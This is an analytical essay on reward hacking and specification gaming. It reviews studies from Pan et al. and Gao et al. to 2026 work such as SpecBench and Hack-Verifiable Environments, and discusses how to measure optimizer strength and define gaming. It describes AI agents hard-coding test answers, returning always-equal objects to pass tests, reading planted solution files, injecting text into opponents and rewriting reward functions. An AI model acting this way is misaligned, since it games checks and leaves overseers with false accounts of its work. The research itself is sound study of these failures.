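In the forum thread *How to measure optimisation power*, one contributor calls Yudkowsky's measure of little practical use and prefers AIQ, a test that averages an agent's reward over many randomly generated environments. For language models, the usual equivalent is a benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of academic subjects. A model's exam result doesn't depend on whether it cheats on a coding task, so researchers can compare the two without circularity. The drawback is that an exam measures what a model knows and can work out, not how much it is optimized against a particular score. Two copies of a model have the same ability before training, even if one is about to train on a flawed score for a thousand steps and the other isn't.

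Measuring ability on the task where gaming may occur can fail badly, although it seems more relevant. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported such a failure in June 2026. It estimates a model's *50 percent time horizon*, which is the length of tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that its estimated horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating.

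METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave a horizon of over 270 hours, well outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them gave about 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

Whether cheating counts as success affects whether GPT-5.6 Sol supports the claim that stronger models game more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, it had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. When cheating doesn't count as success, its horizon is 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. The model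 that cheats most is then not the strongest, which counts against a simple trend. If cheating does count as success, the same runs put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of the others, and the trend looks very strong.

Neither way of scoring a cheat measures ability fairly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the work honestly. When METR discarded the attempts instead, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR therefore also looked at GPT-5.6 Sol's results on other benchmarks and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which is sensible but relies on evidence from outside the test in which the cheating occurred.

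### The experiments of 2022

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), in which hacking occurred with five of nine hand-built proxies, reports one of the first systematic tests of whether stronger agents game more. Pan and colleagues defined strength as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, and they varied it in four ways: the size of the agent's neural network, the number of training steps, how finely it could control its actions, and how accurately it could observe its surroundings. None of these depends on whether the agent games its reward. But finer control also gives an agent new actions, which is different from making it search harder, as the Breakout case showed.

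The researchers mainly varied the agents' size, increasing the number of *parameters* (the values that training adjusts) by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The agents regulated simulated traffic, set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, or gave insulin to a simulated patient.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
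|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards high speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | – |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
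| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Rewards low health risk instead of low cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars trying to join a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. Average speed went up because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the average commute became longer because some passengers never got onto the highway.

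The Riverraid agents with a penalty for shooting behaved quite differently. Pan and colleagues rewarded them for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. With larger networks, the true reward rose along with the proxy, even though this looks like a terrible proxy for a game that gives points for destroying enemies. The larger networks steered better, survived much longer and collected points at checkpoints. Some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulation carried on, but Pan and colleagues don't say that these were the larger ones.

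The count of five depends on the measure of strength. When Pan and colleagues varied the size of the Riverraid networks, they recorded no harm from the proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight. When they trained an agent for longer on what appears to be the same proxy, the true reward rose at first and then fell. In the two experiments with finer control and better observation, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same, so those agents hadn't become any stronger if strength is measured by proxy reward.

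Gao and colleagues varied the amount of optimization much more finely. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgements of pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

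The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n selection followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning they found a similar formula, with log d in place of the last d. They had chosen the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula still fitted. Since they had committed to the formula beforehand, the larger run could have proved them wrong.

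The safety margin between reaching the peak and losing the whole gain can look very different depending on the unit. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, and returns to its starting value at d = 5, a KL divergence of 25. Undoing the gain therefore takes four times as much optimization as reaching the peak when measured by KL divergence, but about 140 million times as much when measured by samples. The peak comes at about n = 1,400, and the gain is undone at about n = 200 billion.

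How much KL divergence counts as strong also depends on the proxy. In Gao's experiments, proxies trained on more judgements held up better under optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) argues that the KL divergence at which the gold score starts to fall must depend on the number of comparisons the proxy was trained on.

Gao and colleagues also tried two sizes of language model, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model wrote better answers before optimization and gained less from it. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical. The researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner, and inferred that it doesn't apply more optimization power to the reward model. They note that a trend might appear with more than two sizes.

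*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. However, the weaker optimizers, which were smaller models and models with less room to move from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer as a shortcut.

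### Results from 2026

Three studies from 2026 varied the size or general ability of language models, and they point in different directions.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. Each agent could see a written specification and a set of tests that checked one feature at a time. A second set of tests, hidden from the agent, checked whether the features worked together. For a database, one visible test might check that it can join two tables and another that it can group rows, while a hidden test checks that it can group the rows of a joined table. The paper measures reward hacking as the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed.

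Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher MMLU scores did much better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden results was smaller, but no model's gap reached zero. Giving an agent more rounds of search didn't reliably close the gap either, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained four sizes of a model that answers questions about images. The model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged what share of the responses were reward hacking.

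| Parameters | Hacking, reward for form only | Hacking, reward with keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Hacking fell with each increase in model size but didn't disappear. When the reward was for form only, the judge also rated 54.9 percent of the largest model's responses as worse than the ones that model gave before reinforcement learning.

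Beigi and colleagues found the opposite trend with their flawed programming tests. The tests had three loopholes, including one that let a program return an object that compares as equal to anything. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80 percent on the flawed tests and less than 10 percent on the complete ones. With the same rewards and training budget, hacks made up 8 percent of the programs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent from one with 7 billion, and 65 percent from one with 14 billion.

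Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like pattern. The smallest model hacked little, but three model sizes are too few to locate a threshold or to distinguish a sudden increase from a steady one between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The smallest model might also have started to hack with more training, since the 14-billion-parameter model started only after 164 steps.

### Training pressure and general ability

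The results look less contradictory if we separate two meanings of strength. *Training pressure* is how hard a process pushes a given model towards the proxy, for instance through more samples or more training steps. *General ability* is what the model can already do. When Gao and colleagues increased the pressure on a given model, the gold score eventually fell. Changing the model's size barely moved the point at which the score fell.

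More ability can increase or reduce gaming. Suppose a model games a task whenever it can't do the task properly but can find an exploit. A small model can do 10 percent of the tasks properly and a large one can do 60 percent. If both models always find the exploit, the small model games 90 percent of the tasks and the large one 40 percent. But suppose finding the exploit takes skill, and the small model finds it 10 percent of the time and the large one 90 percent, whether or not they can do the task properly. Then the small model games 9 percent of the tasks and the large one 36 percent.

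The 2026 studies roughly fit this pattern. A reward that favours refusals is easy to exploit because any model can refuse a question, and in Yao's experiment the larger models hacked less. Building an object that compares equal to everything takes some knowledge of how the tests work. Beigi and colleagues tested for this knowledge by showing their models a fixed set of cheating programs and asking whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The smallest model answered all three questions well for 10 percent of the programs, compared with 62 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model.

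This explanation is a guess after the fact, but researchers could test it by describing the loopholes to every model before training. If the explanation is right, the smallest model should hack far more, and the upward trend should flatten or reverse.

A model can also know about an exploit without using it. Among the models Beigi and colleagues compared, an instruction-trained version of Llama 3 scored highest on the questions about cheating programs, at 82 percent, but its hack rate of 48 percent was lower than those of the other instruction-trained models. Someone can therefore define strength as the ability to find exploits without circular reasoning, if they measure this ability by asking the model questions and leave open whether it will act on what it knows.

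The calculation above also assumes that a model will solve a problem honestly when it can. Enough training pressure can change that. In Beigi's main experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent around step 100, then fell to 12 percent while its pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86 percent. When the researchers switched the reward to the complete tests, the share of honest solutions recovered to nearly half, so the model had kept its ability to solve the problems.

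SpecBench contains a similar case, in which the pressure came from selection alone. An agent asked to write a C compiler first produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it produced a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program and printed the stored answer. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search ranked candidates by visible tests, so it kept the table.

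The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the size of the model. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues heavily rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalized everything else. Of the three algorithms they used, RLOO was the fastest to reach a high reward in the smallest model and GRPO was the slowest. Across models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, RLOO led to hacking in 67 to 68 percent of responses and GRPO in 48 to 53 percent. With the third algorithm, DAPO, hacking fell from 67.2 percent in the smallest model to 45.5 percent in the largest. A trend with model size under one algorithm may therefore not appear under another.

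A new commercial model usually differs from its predecessor in size, in the amount of reinforcement learning, and in what its developer did to discourage cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's record cheating rate could come from any of these differences. Comparisons that isolate the training are more useful. Zhao and colleagues cite one from a 2026 benchmark by Kunal Thaman, in which further reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent.

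### When failure looks like gaming

The way gaming is measured is another reason to doubt that weak models game more. Zhao and colleagues count every gap between results on visible and hidden tests as reward hacking, on the grounds that the specification already requires everything the hidden tests check. But a weak programmer can get each feature of a database to work and then fail to make them work together, which is harder, and so have a large gap without having exploited anything.

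Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the programs suggests that this happened often. Deliberate exploits were rare. Much more commonly, an agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues write that the agent wasn't deliberately hacking. Weaker models failed in this way especially often.

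Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps separate the two explanations. If an agent neglects combinations of features only because nobody tests them, adding such tests to the visible set should fix the problem. For the database task, this cut the gap from 35 percentage points to 9, so the agent had been able to do the work but had no incentive to. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, which they attribute to the difficulty of the work. The gap therefore shrinks as MMLU score rises partly because models with higher scores are better at programming.

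Yao and colleagues tried to solve the same problem by comparing each response with the model's response before reinforcement learning. They looked only at cases where training had raised the reward, and calculated the share of new responses that were hacking. In several settings this share was higher than the share among all responses, which they take as proof that training creates new failures. The higher share is good evidence that the reward favours bad responses. But the calculation doesn't account for whether the old response was any better, so misreading an image both before and after training could still count as a new failure.

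A cleaner experiment would measure each model's ability before testing whether it games. Beigi and colleagues have both a flawed set of tests and a complete one. They could train two copies of each model from the same starting point for the same number of steps, the first on the complete tests and the second on the flawed ones. The number of problems the first copy learns to solve would measure the model's ability. If the first copy solves a problem that the second cheats on, inability is a poor explanation for the cheating. If neither copy solves it, the second may have cheated only because it had no honest way to earn the reward.

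## Can imperfection and gaming be identified before the result is seen?

To test whether strong optimizers always game imperfect objectives, researchers need a fair measure of strength. Before the run, they also have to decide which objectives count as imperfect and which behaviour counts as gaming.

The word "imperfect" looks useless for this purpose because it seems to apply to every objective. An objective is imperfect if it ranks even one pair of behaviours in the wrong order. By that standard, Breakout's score is as imperfect as the score that led an agent to drive a burning boat around a lagoon.

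This objection is weaker than it seems, because if every objective is imperfect, the universal claim becomes "every strong optimizer games every objective", which is easier to refute. The word "imperfect" causes trouble only when a defender of the claim excuses an optimizer that didn't game its objective by calling the objective good enough. To rule out that excuse, somebody has to measure the imperfection before seeing the result. Flaws differ in kind. Pan and colleagues gave some goals the wrong weight, replaced others with a different quantity, and in one case measured too small a stretch of road. Flaws also differ in size, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure that since 2020.

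### Distances between objectives

A proxy reward can differ numerically from the true one and still make the same behaviour best, so subtracting one from the other in every situation can mislead. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not which behaviour is best. The same is true of *potential shaping*, which adds reward when an agent moves to a position with a higher rating and subtracts it when the agent moves back. For example, if a boat gains a point for every metre forward and loses one for every metre back, it gains nothing overall by going in circles, provided that early and late points count equally.

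Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC that ignores both kinds of change. It first converts each reward into a standard form that cancels any shaping. It then takes a sample of moves and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are opposites.

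Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts the result of training, using a simulated maze in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured how far several rewards were from the true one, trained agents on each, and scored the agents by the true reward, where scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | Distance, sample from random moves | Distance, sample from random and expert moves | True reward after training |
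|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, first version | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, second version | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a small distance gave good results and those with a large distance gave bad ones. Gleave and colleagues designed the fifth reward, Mirage, to make the measure fail. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so Mirage looked like the best of the five substitutes, but it trained one of the worst agents.

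Their proof allows for this. It limits how much true reward a perfect optimizer of the proxy can lose, but the limit is proportional to both the distance and a factor K. For every move, K must be at least the ratio of how often the optimized agent makes that move to how often it appears in the sample. If the agent goes straight to a spot that the sample almost never includes, K is very large and the limit permits almost any loss. Knowing K in advance would require knowing where the agent will go.

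A wider sample doesn't fully solve the problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on moves unlike any in their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Correlation also obscures differences in the tails. This formula gives both noisy scores from the earlier example a distance of 0.38 from the goal, although only one of them stays useful under strict selection.

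The size of a flaw also depends on the environment. If an agent's actions have no effect on what happens next, all policies do equally well and even a terrible score costs nothing. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore take the environment's rules into account. Their family of distances gives 0 if and only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a distance of d comes with two guarantees, where U and L are positive constants and the range is the difference in true value between the best policy and the worst:

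- No switch between policies that leaves the proxy reward equal or higher can cost more than U × d × range in true value.
- At least one such switch costs L × d × range or more.

The second guarantee turns the theorem about hackable rewards into a matter of degree, since a greater distance means that a worse switch exists. Neither result shows whether an optimizer will make the switch. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and found that the correlation between distance and the loss from perfect optimization was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a STARC distance. Even the higher correlation leaves about a quarter of the variation in loss unexplained, although the researchers knew both rewards completely.

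The easiest distance between rewards to picture is an angle. Suppose we describe the cleaning robot's policy by how often it cleans the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Each reward is an arrow in three dimensions. The owner's arrow is (1, 1, 1). A score that ignores the kitchen is (1, 1, 0), which is 35 degrees away, and a score that counts only the attic is 55 degrees away. Rewards at 90 degrees are unrelated. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 90 degrees apart, so 35 degrees is a strong resemblance.

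Calculating any of these distances requires the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest using a stand-in trained on a large set of human judgements. If the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward and the proxy is 0.2 from the stand-in, the proxy is at most 0.3 from the true reward, but researchers still have to justify the 0.1. These measures therefore work best in an experiment whose designer chooses the true objective and writes it down.

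### Counting the runs without a fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment of this kind on a large scale. They used four types of small artificial environment:

- square grids from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14, which an agent crosses one step at a time
- grids with a cliff along the bottom, where an agent next to the edge may slip
- environments with 2 to 512 states, in which the researchers chose the effects of each action at random
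- branching trees, in which each action leads to a new fork.

For each environment they drew two rewards at random and called one of them the true reward. They then made ten proxies by mixing in different amounts of the other:

proxy = (1 − t) × true reward + t × other reward.

A small t gives a proxy at a small angle to the true reward, and t = 1 usually gives one nearly unrelated to it.

They set optimization pressure separately, using two methods that don't depend on what happens to the true reward. In the first, the agent receives a bonus for acting randomly. With a huge bonus, the agent acts randomly, and as the bonus shrinks to zero, it approaches the best policy for the proxy. In the second, the agent chooses actions with a higher proxy value more often, and more pressure makes it do so more consistently.

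To measure harm, Karwowski and colleagues rescaled the true reward so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. They took the highest true reward at any level of pressure and subtracted the true reward at full pressure. A result above zero means the true reward peaked and then fell. This happened in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points, which they call "common (albeit not universal)".

The other 80.7 percent matter at least as much for testing the claim. Karwowski and colleagues counted every run, including those in which the agent pursued a flawed proxy and the true reward never fell. These runs are also hard to attribute to weak optimization, because the strongest setting appears to have been 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a perfect optimizer. In environments this small, a researcher can also calculate the perfect policy and check the last step from 0.99 to 1.

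The 19.3 percent depends on which environments, rewards and mixtures the researchers chose, and people who design a score don't mix in random numbers, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real objectives fail. A tiny fall counts the same as a collapse. The mixing formula also allows t = 0, which gives the true reward. If every set of ten included it, the share among imperfect proxies would be 21.4 percent.

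Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls with geometry. They describe a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. An optimizer that follows the proxy's direction also improves the true reward at first, as long as the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90 degrees. When the optimizer reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along that face, and its new direction may reduce the true reward.

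For example, a cleaning robot might have one hour to divide between the attic and the kitchen. The score gives 2 points for an hour in the attic and 1 for an hour in the kitchen. To the owner, an hour in the attic is worth 1 and an hour in the kitchen is worth 2, so the angle between the score and the owner's value is about 37 degrees. An optimizer that starts with an idle robot and always raises the score as fast as it can will add two minutes in the attic for every minute in the kitchen. The hour is used up after 40 minutes in the attic and 20 in the kitchen, and the value to the owner has risen from 0 to 1.33. After that, the score can rise only if the robot moves time from the kitchen to the attic. The score is highest when the robot spends the whole hour in the attic, which lowers the value to the owner to 1.

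Now suppose the robot can spend up to an hour on each room. The score and the angle are the same as before, but the optimizer spends the full hour on the attic and then the full hour on the kitchen, and the value to the owner rises all the way to 3. The angle measures how flawed the score is, but whether the flaw does any harm also depends on what the robot can do.

Karwowski and colleagues turn the explanation into a rule for stopping early. The user supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The optimizer stops once the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. For the robot, with θ at 37 degrees, that threshold is 0.6 × 2.24, or 1.34. With a single hour, the gain is 2.24 until the hour is full and 0.71 afterwards, so the optimizer stops exactly at the peak. With an hour for each room, the gain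 drops to 1 when the attic's hour is full, so the optimizer stops there at a value of 2, although continuing would have raised it to 3.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It is cautious because it protects against every possible true reward within the angle, including ones that nobody holds. If the real angle is larger than the user's limit, the guarantee no longer applies.

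Unlike the remark that all objectives are imperfect, the rule also gives, before the run, the earliest point at which harm is possible. If the true reward drops before that point, the angle must have been larger than the user believed.

### Four definitions of gaming

Karwowski and colleagues looked for a fall in the true reward, but other researchers define gaming differently. Suppose an agent has to write a program that converts the dates in customers' records to a single format. Ten visible tests determine its score, and a second set is hidden from it. A perfect program would handle every record. The agent's first program handles 60 percent of them and passes six visible tests. After a long search, its program handles 80 percent of the records and passes 80 percent of the hidden tests. It also passes all ten visible tests, but only because it contains stored answers to two that it would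 otherwise fail.

| Definition of gaming | Evidence from this run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any shortfall from the best achievable | The program handles 80 percent of records instead of 100. | Gaming |
| The proxy rises while the true value falls | Visible tests rose from 60 to 100 percent, and real records from 60 to 80. | Not gaming |
| A person judges that the behaviour violates the intent | The program contains stored answers. | Gaming |
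| A gap between visible and held-out tests | The program passes 100 percent of one set and 80 percent of the other. | Gaming, by 20 points |

The first definition is the broadest. It matches Wang and Huang's proof, in which an agent is hacking if it neglects an unmeasured dimension even slightly. Under this definition, the agent's first program would also be gaming, though it used no search or stored answers and handled only 60 percent of the records. The definition alone is therefore not enough to distinguish gaming from a lack of skill.

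The second definition is stricter, but it needs a starting point. The final program is 20 points better than the first one, but if a program halfway through the search had handled 85 percent of the records, the final one would be 5 points worse than that program, and Karwowski's measure would register a fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives two descriptions of reward hacking. Its formal section describes it as a decrease in the true reward, while its introduction also includes behaviour that bypasses the intended objective, which would cover the stored answers.

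A person has to read the code, because the percentages alone don't show whether the program is gaming the tests. A program with no stored answers could have exactly the same three percentages if it handled every date format in the visible tests but missed some formats found elsewhere. Most people would call that program unfinished rather than dishonest, and only the third verdict in the table would change.

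The gap between tests, which *SpecBench* uses, is the easiest measure to calculate and to specify in advance. Besides mistaking unfinished work for gaming, it can miss real cheating. If the hidden tests leaked and the agent stored those answers too, the gap would vanish while the cheating got worse.

A defender who chooses the definition after the run can count this program as a confirmation, and a sceptic can count it as a failed prediction. Researchers can avoid this by naming one definition beforehand or by reporting the result under all four. Reporting all four would also show how often the choice matters.

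### Surprises that designers welcomed

Intent is especially hard to judge when nobody imagined the behaviour beforehand. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues gathered many such cases from researchers who evolve programs and simulated robots through repeated variation and selection.

In one case, a program had to learn to stop a landing aircraft gently. It learned to apply a braking force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic, and the simulator recorded the force as zero. The program got an excellent score for a landing that would have wrecked a real aircraft.

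In another case, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to have many different gaits, so that if it was damaged it could switch to one that still worked. They searched for gaits in which each foot touched the ground for a given share of the time, and assumed that a gait with no foot contact was impossible. But the search found one in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

Both solutions met the stated requirement in unforeseen ways, but only walking on elbows was useful, because the people involved wanted a large stock of gaits. If the robot had been meant to carry a camera on its back, the same gait would have been a clear case of gaming. Surprise is therefore a poor test of gaming, since a solution that the designers failed to imagine may still serve their aims.

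When people decide on the label afterwards, their aims can also shift to suit the result. A team may call a result creative if it likes it and a hack if it doesn't. Writing down beforehand what the outcome must achieve is a better safeguard than listing forbidden tricks, since the interesting tricks are those that nobody thought of. For the aircraft, the requirement could have been a maximum force, checked in a second simulator with different arithmetic. The landing would have failed that standard even if nobody had anticipated the overflow.

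Even perfect labels wouldn't give a collection like this a count of the cases without gaming.

### Exploits planted in advance

Researchers can define what counts as gaming before a run by planting the exploits themselves. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, using text versions of games such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. Each AI agent could play the game and also explore a simulated file system, where the researchers had planted four kinds of exploit. In single-player games, an agent could open a file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's source code. In two-player games, it could read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Software recorded a hack whenever an agent used one of these exploits, so nobody had to interpret the agent's behaviour afterwards.

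This design deals with two of the three rescues in the Breakout case. A defender can't say that the game offered nothing to exploit, because the researchers put an exploit there. A planted exploit also can't go unnoticed, although the software would miss any that the researchers hadn't planted.

Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games, in sequences of three games. Agents used an exploit in 17.2 percent of sequences, averaged across four kinds of exploit. The rate was 34.8 percent for bugs, 17.5 percent for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7 percent for solution files and 3.8 percent for inserting text. Rates by model ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

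They then varied how hard the games were for five of these models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 Plus and GPT-5 Codex. Wordle allowed two to six guesses, the Tower of Hanoi had three to seven disks, and a sliding-tile puzzle was scrambled with 5 to 50 random moves. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. Longer games can't explain any increase in Wordle, because the harder levels allowed fewer guesses. However, each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs. With a true rate of 30 percent, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

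The result fits the earlier suggestion that models game the tasks they can't do properly. It also means that a hack rate depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the model. Across the 12 models, ability and hacking had no simple relationship. In games without a hack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won most often, at 58.3 percent, and Gemma 4 31B least often, at 39.6 percent, yet their hack rates were almost the same, at 9.5 and 9.0 percent. The models weren't trained on the games, so the experiment can't show what more training pressure would do.

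Planting the exploit doesn't fully settle whether using it is gaming. The standard Wordle instructions told agents they could use the file system and didn't forbid opening other files. Roth and colleagues left this ambiguous on purpose, because real instructions also leave a lot out. They acknowledge, too, that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. Reading a solution file reliably helped agents win, but some other hacks brought no clear advantage. A hack that doesn't raise the score isn't gaming in the sense used here.

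The clearest evidence about intent comes from runs whose instructions explicitly ruled out hacking. Every model hacked less often under these instructions, but the rates didn't fall to zero. An agent that exploits a bug after being told not to has violated an intention that somebody wrote down beforehand.

A cheating rate of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that would cheat may not have looked for a way to do it. In a separate Wordle experiment, the Qwen and Kimi models opened the solution file in every run when their instructions gave its location, and in no run when they had to find it. The first result suggests that the models in the second case hadn't looked for the file, unless those in the first took the mention of it as permission to open it.

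### How valid the evidence is

Even a well-defined hack in a game may be weak evidence about anything else. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined this problem in a review of the evidence. They scored 19 studies of AI behaviour that might contribute to a loss of human control. Three of the researchers rated each study independently on three questions:

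- Does it measure the behaviour it claims to measure?
- Does it cover all the important aspects of that behaviour?
- Do its findings apply outside the experiment?

Only two of the studies concerned reward hacking. In 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and his co-authors tested whether reasoning models would cheat at chess. In 2024, Carson Denison and his co-authors trained language models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to, though less than 1 percent of the time.

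Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence from both studies as "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that the behaviour will occur. The chess study got a good mark on the first question and cautious marks on the other two, and the second study got cautious marks on all three. The reviewers noted that the two studies measured related but different things, and that neither showed how readily the behaviour would appear without special prompting or training. None of the 19 studies got a good mark for whether its findings apply outside the experiment.

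The search for studies ended in August 2025, so the review doesn't include *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. That work would probably do well on the first of the same three questions, since software detects a hack that the researchers defined beforehand, though there is some doubt about curious agents. Its coverage is narrower because all four exploits involve an imitation file system. It is unclear whether the results apply to paid work with real files.

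Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and they warn that this favours striking positive findings because null results attract less attention. They argue that this bias makes their modest verdict more secure, since even a favourable selection didn't support a stronger one. The missing null results are a more serious problem for the claim about optimizers, because a strong optimizer that doesn't exploit a known flaw could refute it.

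## What observations would count against each version

A strong optimizer that does not exploit a known flaw in its objective would refute the universal version of the claim, but it would barely count against the frequency version, which allows for exceptions. A run without gaming therefore means little until the people arguing about it say which version they are testing.

| Version | What it forbids | Have researchers observed it? | Rescue that remains open |
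|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | One strong optimizer that doesn't game one imperfect objective | Yes, in small artificial environments | The claim concerns complex tasks, not toy problems. |
| Threshold, without a number | An imperfect objective that even the strongest possible optimizer doesn't game | Yes, but only where someone can calculate what a perfect optimizer would do | In any larger environment, the optimizer was too weak. |
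| Threshold, with an upper limit | An optimizer beyond the limit that doesn't game the objective | Unclear, because defenders rarely state a limit | The measure of strength was wrong for this optimizer. |
| Trend | Gaming that stays level or falls as strength rises, with the objective fixed | Yes, for some objectives and some measures of strength | Strength means something else. |
| Frequency | A share of gamed objectives below the stated one | Yes, if the stated share is 95 percent | The cases weren't typical. |

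The cleaning robot with a full hour for each room refutes the universal version as it stands. Its score weights the rooms wrongly, but a perfect optimizer still gives the owner the highest value possible. This isn't gaming even under the broadest definition, which counts any shortfall from the best achievable result.

The robot is also a counterexample to the threshold version, because no optimizer can be stronger than a perfect one. Karwowski and colleagues similarly found that the true reward never fell in about four-fifths of their data points, even close to perfect optimization. Some of those runs may still have ended below the best achievable result, so they are counterexamples only if gaming means a fall in true reward.

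A defender can reply that nobody meant the claim to cover a robot with two rooms. This restriction is reasonable, but it creates a new claim about complex tasks, and someone has to specify which tasks count as complex before the next result comes in.

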